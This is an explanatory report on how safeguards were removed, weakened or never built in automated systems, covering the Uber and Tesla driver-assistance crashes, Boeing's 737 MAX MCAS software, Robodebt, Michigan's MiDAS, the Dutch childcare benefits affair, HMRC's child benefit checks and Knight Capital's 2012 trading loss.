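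Before the crash, Uber had evidence that some operators were not watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed video from the cars' inward-facing cameras and caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Yet it seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, because it used motorised dummies to train operators for such crossings.

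At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations had the duties of a safety manager. These checks belong in the "never built" category, and it is hard to test whether they would have prevented the crash. A safety plan might have gone unused, but it could have helped someone notice what three separate decisions had in common. Uber had switched off Volvo's braking, restricted its own and removed the second operator. These decisions removed checks that depended less on the driver or not at all, and increased the number of situations in which only her attention could prevent harm. Automation also made the driver, now the main defence against a collision, less reliable, since people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

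### Limits that Tesla did not enforce

Uber had removed or restricted existing protections, whereas the dispute over Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, is mostly about protections that Tesla never built or made too weak. Autopilot can steer and adjust the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. Tesla could have confined it to suitable roads and monitored drivers' attention more strictly.

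The NTSB had raised concerns about how cars monitor driver engagement before most of the crashes that regulators later studied. It found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation had contributed to a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in May 2016, and then recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, find better ways to detect when drivers were disengaged and alert them. After a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018, the board criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement", according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*. When it investigated a 2019 death in Delray Beach, Florida, it also faulted Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions the company had designed it for.

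The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began its own investigation in August 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported that by June 2022 the inquiry covered 830,000 vehicles, and the agency had found drivers using Autopilot in areas where its capabilities were limited. That month NHTSA expanded the inquiry to study how Autopilot might undermine drivers' supervision.

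The agency's closing analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, 2024), covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. Investigators set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these 211 crashes killed a total of 14 people.

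For 109 frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard:

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In a partly different set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's own test of engagement. A monitor that a driver can satisfy without watching the road measures the wrong thing, which is a different problem from a driver defeating a safeguard by ignoring a good monitor.

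The visibility figures show that attention would have prevented many of the crashes or made them less severe, but they are weaker evidence that stricter monitoring would have made drivers pay attention. NHTSA's comparison with other carmakers adds some evidence for this. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use in many situations. Autopilot also resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and switched off its own steering if they persisted, while the rival systems that NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving.

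A rival's product can show that a stronger check was practical, but a reliable comparison of crash rates would be better evidence that the check worked. NHTSA could not make that comparison from Tesla's data. Tesla received automatic crash data mostly when an airbag or similar device had deployed, and an airbag deploys in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The agency instead relied partly on the circumstances of individual crashes, which do not show how much safer or more dangerous Autopilot was per mile.

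Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled every model equipped with Autopilot and acknowledged in its filing that the system's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances. The remedy was a software update that added checks on drivers who used automatic steering off controlled-access highways or while approaching traffic controls. According to Teslarati, drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention could lose access to the feature. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another to assess whether the update was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reported that the agency attributed the crashes to driver misuse and also found Tesla's monitoring of drivers inappropriate. These findings are compatible because misuse can be the active failure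 and weak monitoring the latent condition.

In 2021 Tesla began building cars without radar, relying mainly on cameras. In October 2024 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into crashes involving Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software in poor visibility, such as glare or fog. The loss of radar is unlikely to be the main explanation for the earlier Autopilot crashes, because NHTSA found that drivers reacted late or not at all with every version of Tesla's hardware.

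### How Boeing changed the 737 MAX's flight-control software

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs. In each case, a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

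The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added because the MAX's larger engines made the plane less stable in some situations. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. It used a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

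The Democratic majority staff of a US congressional committee traced the history of the MCAS software in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). Boeing originally designed MCAS for higher speeds and for conditions that airline flights do not normally encounter. It could act only if both the angle of attack and the g-force, the load felt in a tight turn, exceeded set values. It could then move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

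In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and roughly quadrupled the maximum movement, to 2.5 degrees. A plane can approach a stall at low speed without a high g-force, so still requiring one would have stopped MCAS from acting where Boeing now wanted it. By the time of the crashes, a false angle reading was enough to trigger the software in an ordinary climb.

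The g-force condition had also protected against a broken sensor, because a false angle reading could not trigger MCAS unless the plane was manoeuvring hard. When Boeing extended the software without this condition, it needed another way to detect a bad reading. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them.

Boeing had already built a more cautious version for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker:

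| Feature | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors supplying MCAS | At least two | One at a time |
| Movements of the stabiliser | One per activation | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Enough to put the plane into an unrecoverable dive |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the stick | Carry out the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

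The tanker, like the Therac-20, is an earlier design that shows the missing protection was feasible. On that evidence, the MAX's single sensor fits the "not carried over" category, and the g-force condition fits "removed". But the two aircraft have different jobs, and the comparison does not show that Boeing started from the tanker's software and deliberately took its protections out.

Boeing also intended the MAX to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software tied the alert to an optional cockpit display, so the alert did not work on planes whose airlines had not bought the display. A working alert could have helped pilots or mechanics identify a bad sensor, but it would not have stopped MCAS from acting on its readings.

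### What Boeing knew about the single sensor

Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. That judgement depended on Boeing's assumption that an activation would look to pilots like a runaway stabiliser, a well-known fault, and that they would respond within four seconds.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents from 2015 to 2018 but never reported it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. No specific FAA rule required Boeing to do so. The simulator tests also left out the many other warnings that a failed sensor would set off, and the NTSB later found that Boeing had not evaluated how these combined alerts might affect pilots.

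Engineers raised the problem of a bad sensor several times. In December 2015, one asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS worked against his attempts to trim the plane, another asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third engineer said this was not a safety issue, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the plane badly out of trim. Attendees at a review meeting that month concluded that other systems would react to the failure and that Boeing did not need to redesign MCAS.

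These emails may have been less conspicuous at the time than they look in hindsight. The committee received about 600,000 pages of records, and large aircraft programmes generate many questions that turn out not to matter. But the engineers described the failure that later occurred, and the review considered it directly, so the records are good evidence that Boeing knew of the hazard. They also show that the people who dismissed it wrongly believed that pilots or other systems would handle it.

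Boeing told the committee that technical experts and pilots had considered repeated MCAS activation and decided that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques. It also said it had repeatedly told the FAA that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version in flight tests. An international review of the certification found that the FAA had some knowledge of MCAS, but that Boeing had delivered information in fragments to disconnected groups. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

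### The pressure to avoid simulator training

A central aim of the MAX programme was to let pilots of the previous 737 fly the new one without simulator training. The FAA grades the training pilots need to switch between models on a scale from Level A to Level E. Boeing wanted the MAX to require nothing above Level B, which airlines can provide through lectures or computer courses.

MCAS threatened that aim. According to notes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff feared that stressing that MCAS was new could lead to more demanding certification and training. They planned to keep using the name internally but describe the software externally as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. A related entry in a Boeing database recorded a complaint that every new "buzzword" meant costs for the company and its airlines, through changes to manuals and training. Boeing later emphasised, correctly,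 that the team had decided to keep the MCAS name, but the team had also agreed on the external description.

On 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did. Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, testified that the company had wanted to give pilots only the information they needed to fly the plane. The committee considered this inconsistent with the 2013 notes, but said it was hard to know whether Boeing had deliberately deceived anyone or shown poor judgement.

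On the previous flight of the plane that crashed off Jakarta, the same sensor fault set off MCAS, but a third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening. He told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. This suggests that the right information could save a plane, although the crew also had an extra person to help. The captain did not record the use of the cut-out switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

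Informing pilots was still a weaker safeguard than a second sensor. The FAA issued an emergency directive after the Lion Air crash, but the Ethiopian crew still lost control four months later. On both flights the left sensor gave false readings, so software that compared it with the right one could have detected the disagreement and kept MCAS from acting. Such a comparison would very likely have prevented both crashes. After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors.

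### What the official inquiries into the 737 MAX concluded

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee attributed the Lion Air crash to both MCAS and other factors. Its final report listed nine contributing factors, including the software's reliance on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. The committee's report called the design and certification of MCAS "inadequate" and said that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had covered the software, The Phnom Penh Post reported.

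Other factors arose outside Boeing. A mechanic had fitted a miscalibrated replacement sensor the day before, and nobody detected the error. The crew did not manage the alerts and repeated activations effectively. The Indonesian investigators attributed this partly to the difficulty of the situation and partly to weaknesses the pilots had shown in earlier training, according to a summary from the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. These failures help explain why the plane crashed when it had survived the previous day. The case for a second sensor still stands, because its purpose would have been to protect passengers from a bad part or a struggling crew.

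The plane that crashed in Ethiopia had no known technical problems before take-off. According to the Ethiopian investigators' interim report of March 2020, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites, the left sensor began to give false readings after a normal take-off, and MCAS activated four times. The second crash is therefore harder to attribute to a known maintenance fault than the first.

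The House committee traced the causes furthest back, to mistaken technical assumptions, poor management and a lack of transparency at Boeing, and to grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Republicans on the committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, which is a reason to be careful with its judgements about motive. But its account of the design rests largely on Boeing's own documents, and the Indonesian investigators independently identified reliance on a single sensor as a cause.

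### Speed, cost and false alarms

Companies dropped only some of these checks to move faster. Uber's removal of the second operator is the clearest case, because the company said the change let it put more test cars on the road. Its decision to leave Volvo's braking off is less clear. Solving the technical conflict would have taken time, but neither company cited a deadline as the reason for leaving it unsolved.

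JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect the production schedule. The 2013 notes directly tie the way Boeing described MCAS to the cost of training and certification. The link between cost and the single sensor is less direct. When engineers discussed a faulty reading in 2016, they justified the design by saying they expected pilots and other systems to provide protection. Commercial pressure may have made that reassurance easier to accept, but the emails do not show anyone rejecting a second sensor to save money or time.

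Uber had a different motive for its one-second pause, which was meant to stop the car from braking for hazards that did not exist. Tesla's cars have had that problem too. NHTSA investigated complaints that they slowed suddenly at higher speeds with no obstacle ahead. It closed the inquiry partly because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect. False alarms can still be dangerous in other circumstances, and drivers who get too many may stop using the system. But Uber could have reduced false alarms without preventing the car from braking hard once a collision had become unavoidable.

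NHTSA's closing analysis of Autopilot does not examine why Tesla chose weaker monitoring than its rivals. One possible motive is commercial, since strict monitoring can annoy drivers and make a feature less attractive.

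## What was found behind wrongful automated benefit decisions?

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government scheme known as Robodebt used an unlawful calculation to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people who had received social security benefits. A royal commission obtained more than 958,000 documents about the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the commission's final report, including its account of how staff checked for overpayments before the scheme.

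### What staff checked before Robodebt

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had for years compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Staff treated a difference as a reason to look further, because it did not prove an overpayment. Each year they reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to provide more detailed payment information. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

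Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the review:

| | Before 2015 | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's reported figure | A reason to review the file | Enough to establish a debt |
| Who had to find further evidence | Compliance officers | The recipient |
| Averaging of income | In limited cases, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic, unless the department accepted other information |
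| Role of staff | Carried out each review | As small as possible |
| Scale | About 20,000 files a year | 866,857 possible overpayments from the first three financial years covered |

The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

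### How averaging produces a false debt

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that someone who had no work in one fortnight would get help then. The employer's income figure usually covered a longer period, often a whole financial year, and Robodebt divided it evenly among the fortnights.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses the job. They claim benefits for the next 13 fortnights and correctly report no income. If the employer reported the A$26,000 as income for the whole financial year, averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

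A simplified benefit of A$550 a fortnight illustrates the resulting debt. A recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of it for each further dollar earned.

| Income used | Income per fortnight on benefits | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | A$0 | A$550 | A$7,150 |
| Averaged | A$1,000 | A$125 | A$1,625 |

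The department would claim the difference of A$5,525, and a 10% penalty would raise the bill to about A$6,078. The person owes nothing.

Someone else might have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefits for the second half and declared no income. That person really would owe A$5,525, but the tax office would hold the same annual income figure for both people. An employer's payment records from March would distinguish the two cases, and compliance officers used to request such records. Exact employment dates would also have helped, because averaging over July to December would have put no income in the later fortnights. But employers did not have to give the tax office dates more precise than the financial year.

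The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014, its analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated manually, according to a summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some of these people may still have owed money, but a different amount. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to its online system.

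### Would the old checks have prevented the harm?

The commission wrote that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). But having a person in the process was not enough. In 2015, before the online system was ready, staff ran a manual version that still relied on the employer's figure when a recipient did not respond. In 2017 the government added a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt, but the debts remained unlawful. The important safeguard was the officer's search for evidence of what the recipient had earned each fortnight.

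That search also limited how many debts the department could claim. At 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed about 43 years to review the first 866,857 discrepancies. The old process would therefore have prevented most of the false debts, partly by making a scheme of this size impossible, but also most of the planned savings. The commission thought those savings were overestimated anyway, because staff had probably already recovered most of the money from the earlier years.

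### What happened to the 2014 legal advice

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, recognised the legal problem before the scheme reached ministers. In November 2014 one of its officials wrote in an email that the proposal was "flawed" because the law required fortnightly assessment of employment income, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department's lawyers also advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the law.

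In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, was briefed that the proposal would need a change in the law. He agreed that the two departments should develop it and work on the necessary change. By 3 March, officials had prepared a version for Cabinet that no longer mentioned averaging. In it they stated that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how the department assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

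Legal review is also a safeguard, and here the lawyers had found the fault. Officials left their warning out of the document on which ministers based their decision, so it had no effect. The commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the averaging had been dropped, since the number of planned reviews was unchanged and the expected savings were nearly the same. It also noted that the missing legislation would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, which would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

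The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017. Social Services officials first supplied newer internal advice that supported averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 advice and falsely said that the Department of Human Services had since changed the proposal to let people correct the figures. The proposal had always included that opportunity. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound.

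In August 2018 outside solicitors gave the department draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department did not have the advice finalised or act on it. The government kept relying solely on averaged income until November 2019. By then the Solicitor-General had reached a similar conclusion and a recipient was challenging a debt in court. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.75 billion of other debts.

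Officials defended averaging as a long-standing practice that they used only as a last resort. The commission accepted that staff had sometimes averaged income legitimately, when other evidence showed that earnings were regular. But in the 2015 pilot about 60% of recipients had not responded, so the department could expect to use averaging in most cases. Two of the officials who developed the idea said they had thought averaging complied with the law because it produced a fortnightly figure. The commission found no evidence that they knew in mid-2014 that this was wrong.

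Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, called her failure to correct the misleading Cabinet document an oversight, but the commission concluded that she had known it was misleading and stayed silent. Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The commission rejected this as untrue and found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the proposal no longer needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that neither Campbell nor Morrison had engaged in corrupt conduct, but that two other officials had.

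### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Like Robodebt, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) claimed debts automatically, but it also made findings of fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS searched unemployment claimants' records for discrepancies, automatically decided whether the claimants had committed fraud, and began collecting money by intercepting their tax refunds and taking part of their wages.

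The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the system flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of these and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93% figure applied to cases handled solely by computer.

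A larger review followed, with results in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed:

| Who handled the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

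These figures suggest that human review helped but was far from reliable. If the reversal rate for computer-only cases had also been 44%, there would have been about 16,500 fewer false findings. This estimate is rough because the cases sent to investigators may have differed from the start. The comparison may also understate the value of investigators, because it includes only people who received a penalty and leaves out anyone an investigator had already cleared.

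The agency said that most of the people whose cases were reversed had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal does not always mean that the records were wrong. A discrepancy can reveal an overpayment, but proving fraud also requires evidence of intent, which the computer could not get from the records alone. In other cases, the agency made much the same error as in Robodebt. It relied on quarterly wages from an employer and later discovered that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits.

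It is unclear why Michigan let a computer make these findings. Government Technology reported that officials would not say how or why the false accusations had happened, or confirm or deny a problem with data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), and kept using MiDAS with human verification. Human review was therefore practical, as was already clear from the 22,589 cases that involved an investigator.

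### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits affair lacked two protections. Tax officials skipped the individual assessments they should have made, and the law did not protect parents from disproportionate repayments, or at least officials and judges read it that way.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and checked their entitlement later. In 2014 it suspected fraud at a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped payments to families using the agency, without first establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 of these families. The authority normally had to decide each family's entitlement on the evidence, so in the terms used for the other cases, it had removed a check.

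The second problem affected parents who had made a mistake. If a parent had received €10,000 but could not prove that they had paid the last €500 of their own share of the costs, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. The law had no general hardship clause that let officials reduce the amount, and parliament added one only in 2020. Officials could therefore say they were applying the law as written, and for years the country's highest administrative court agreed. In October 2019 the court changed its position and ruled that the law did allow proportionate repayment, so on this reading the protection had always been available but nobody had used it.

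In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), published in December 2020, a parliamentary committee criticised the authority's group approach. It also held ministers, parliament and the administrative courts responsible for violating basic principles of the rule of law. A second parliamentary inquiry examined fraud policy more widely. In *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), published in February 2024, it found failures in all three branches of the state and warned that the same thing could happen again.

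Automation had a smaller role in the Netherlands than in Australia or Michigan. The tax authority used a risk model to select applications for staff to examine. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality as an indicator in the model, and had kept records of dual nationality that it no longer needed. The model helps explain whose applications staff examined, but not why officials demanded such large repayments.

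An individual assessment would have spared many families who had done nothing wrong, but it would have done much less for parents who had made a small mistake, as long as officials and judges believed the law required full repayment.

### The payroll check that the UK tax authority dropped

In August 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began a large exercise to stop paying child benefit to people who had moved abroad. The most recent official account is the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The Home Office compared claimants' details with airline passenger records and identified people who seemed to have left the country. HMRC staff then suspended their payments and wrote to ask them for proof that they lived in the UK.

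HMRC knew that the travel records were unreliable on their own. The records listed people who had booked a flight and then cancelled. Someone who flew out and came back by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border could appear never to have returned. The Home Office had advised HMRC not to determine residence from the data alone.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs that a person was still working in the UK, before anyone suspended a payment. At a workshop in May 2025, operational, analytical and policy staff moved this check to the end of the enquiry, after the family had already lost its payments. HMRC told the auditors that this was mainly because the experienced staff it had planned to use were delayed, and it thought the check was too complicated for their temporary replacements.

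| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided by April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC eventually cleared 14,156 people in the rollout, 38% of them through the payroll check. This is only a rough guide to how many suspensions the check would have prevented, because the restored version was simpler and more favourable to claimants, and HMRC applied it only to enquiries that were still open. The other 62% might have lost their payments even with the check in place, as 1,411 eligible people did in the pilot.

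Advance notice would have helped more claimants than the payroll check would have. In both the pilot and the first rollout, HMRC suspended payments before giving people a chance to reply. The missing payroll check received much of the attention because HMRC had once had it, but the lack of advance notice affected everyone whose payments HMRC suspended. When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it restored the early payroll check and gave claimants at least a month to provide evidence before stopping any money.

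HMRC also accidentally extended the period covered by the travel data, from the previous 12 months in the pilot to five years in the rollout, and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made it more likely that the exercise would include parents whose child had been born after the apparent absence.

The government's explanation for the missing check changed. A minister said in one answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, that HMRC had "inadvertently omitted" it and that, based on the pilot, HMRC expected most of the suspensions to be correct. But the pilot had included the check, so its results were a poor guide to a process without it. The explanation given in another ministerial answer in January 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026), was that HMRC had removed the check to streamline the process. The auditors' account of the workshop supports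 this later explanation.

HMRC had reasonable arguments for the exercise itself, but they do not justify dropping the payroll check. It said staff, not a computer, decided whether to suspend each payment. The obvious alternative was to make every claimant reconfirm their eligibility regularly, which would have burdened far more people. HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million, and the National Audit Office said the experience should not deter HMRC from using new methods. However, by the end of October 2025, HMRC had trained its new staff to carry out a simplified payroll check, which suggests it could have done so before the rollout.

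### Savings, staff time and political pressure

Australian officials had a strong financial reason to avoid manual checks. The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from matching people's incomes. Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the commission described intense pressure on public servants to deliver the savings. In the Netherlands, news reports in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were exploiting the benefits system increased political pressure to be tough on fraud.

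HMRC also expected large savings, but the evidence about the payroll check suggests a more ordinary problem. The people at the workshop were dealing with a staff shortage, and no single senior official was responsible for the exercise. Nobody formally assessed how the change might affect claimants.

When a check is missing, benefit agencies can also mistake the resulting errors for success. If an agency wrongly stops a payment or collects a false debt, it counts the money as a saving unless the person successfully challenges the decision. Under Robodebt, a person who did not respond could receive a debt based on averaged income. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so its figures for ineligible claimants may include some eligible people who never saw the letter or gave up. This could have made even the pilot look more accurate than it was. HMRC tracked the losses it prevented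 but had no direct measures or targets for how claimants fared.

### How officials treated early warnings

Australian officials received warnings from people who saw different parts of the scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in 2016 that the new process did not gather the information needed to calculate debts properly. She wrote to Campbell in January 2017, and the commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with her concerns. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those individual cases but kept using averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. By July 2017 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, knew that families had linked at least two suicides to the scheme, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

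In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards the Eindhoven families and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

HMRC reacted much faster than the Australian government. Calls from claimants rose in early October 2025, and by the end of the month HMRC had stopped opening new enquiries and begun to restore the payroll check. It also had less to lose by admitting the mistake, because it could bring back the check and continue looking for people who had moved abroad. The Australian government could not give up averaging without losing the basis for most of the debts it was claiming.

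## What was found behind trading failures?

An automated trading error can do its damage in minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to notice that a check is missing. On 1 August 2012, an error at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, traced the error to decisions up to nine years old in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

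### How Knight lost $460 million

Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. SMARS could divide an order into smaller "child" orders and send them one after another. An old feature of the program, Power Peg, relied on a function that counted the shares traded so far and stopped the child orders once the customer's order was complete.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in the program so that another application could use it. After that, Power Peg would send orders without end if anything activated it. Knight did not retest the old code after the move. The defect was what Reason calls a latent condition, since it did no harm while the code was unused.

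In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation, and none did.

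When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market, so its staff tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and more incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

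### Which of Knight's checks had ever existed

Only the counting function was a safeguard that Knight once had and then lost, and the SEC found that Knight had disabled it inadvertently. Knight had never built the others into SMARS, although it had something similar elsewhere in the firm:

| Check | What happened to it | Evidence that Knight could have had it |
|---|---|---|
| Count of shares already traded | Disabled by accident in 2005 | Power Peg had used it |
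| Second person's review of new installations | Never built | Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code |
| Comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS | Never built | Another part of the system recognised that the customers' orders were complete |
| Automatic stop at a capital limit for the whole firm | Never built | One trading group had automatic stops for some of its strategies |
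| Alert for a faulty installation | Never built | An internal system emailed staff about the error |

The emails began at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. Staff received 97 of them, each mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review such messages. The SEC did not report how many similar emails arrived on an ordinary day, so it is unclear how much these stood out.

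Knight's servers provide an unusually good test of what would have happened without the missed installation. The seven with the new code processed the same kind of order correctly, and failed as the eighth had only after staff removed that code. Finding the missed server before the market opened would therefore have prevented the loss. It is less certain that a second technician would have found it, as the SEC wrote only that a double-check "could have" done so.

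A capital limit would have reduced the loss but not prevented it. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Staff had to watch a monitoring tool that did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the limit within about a second. Stopping orders at $2 million might have interrupted normal business, because the account also held positions from other sources. But at the same average rate, even a firm-wide limit of $500 million would have halted trading after about three and a half minutes, when the positions were less than a tenth of their final size.

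When Knight reviewed its controls in 2011, its staff mainly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, which was a poor way to find missing controls. That October, a trading desk accidentally kept using test data after a disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the specific faults without considering whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

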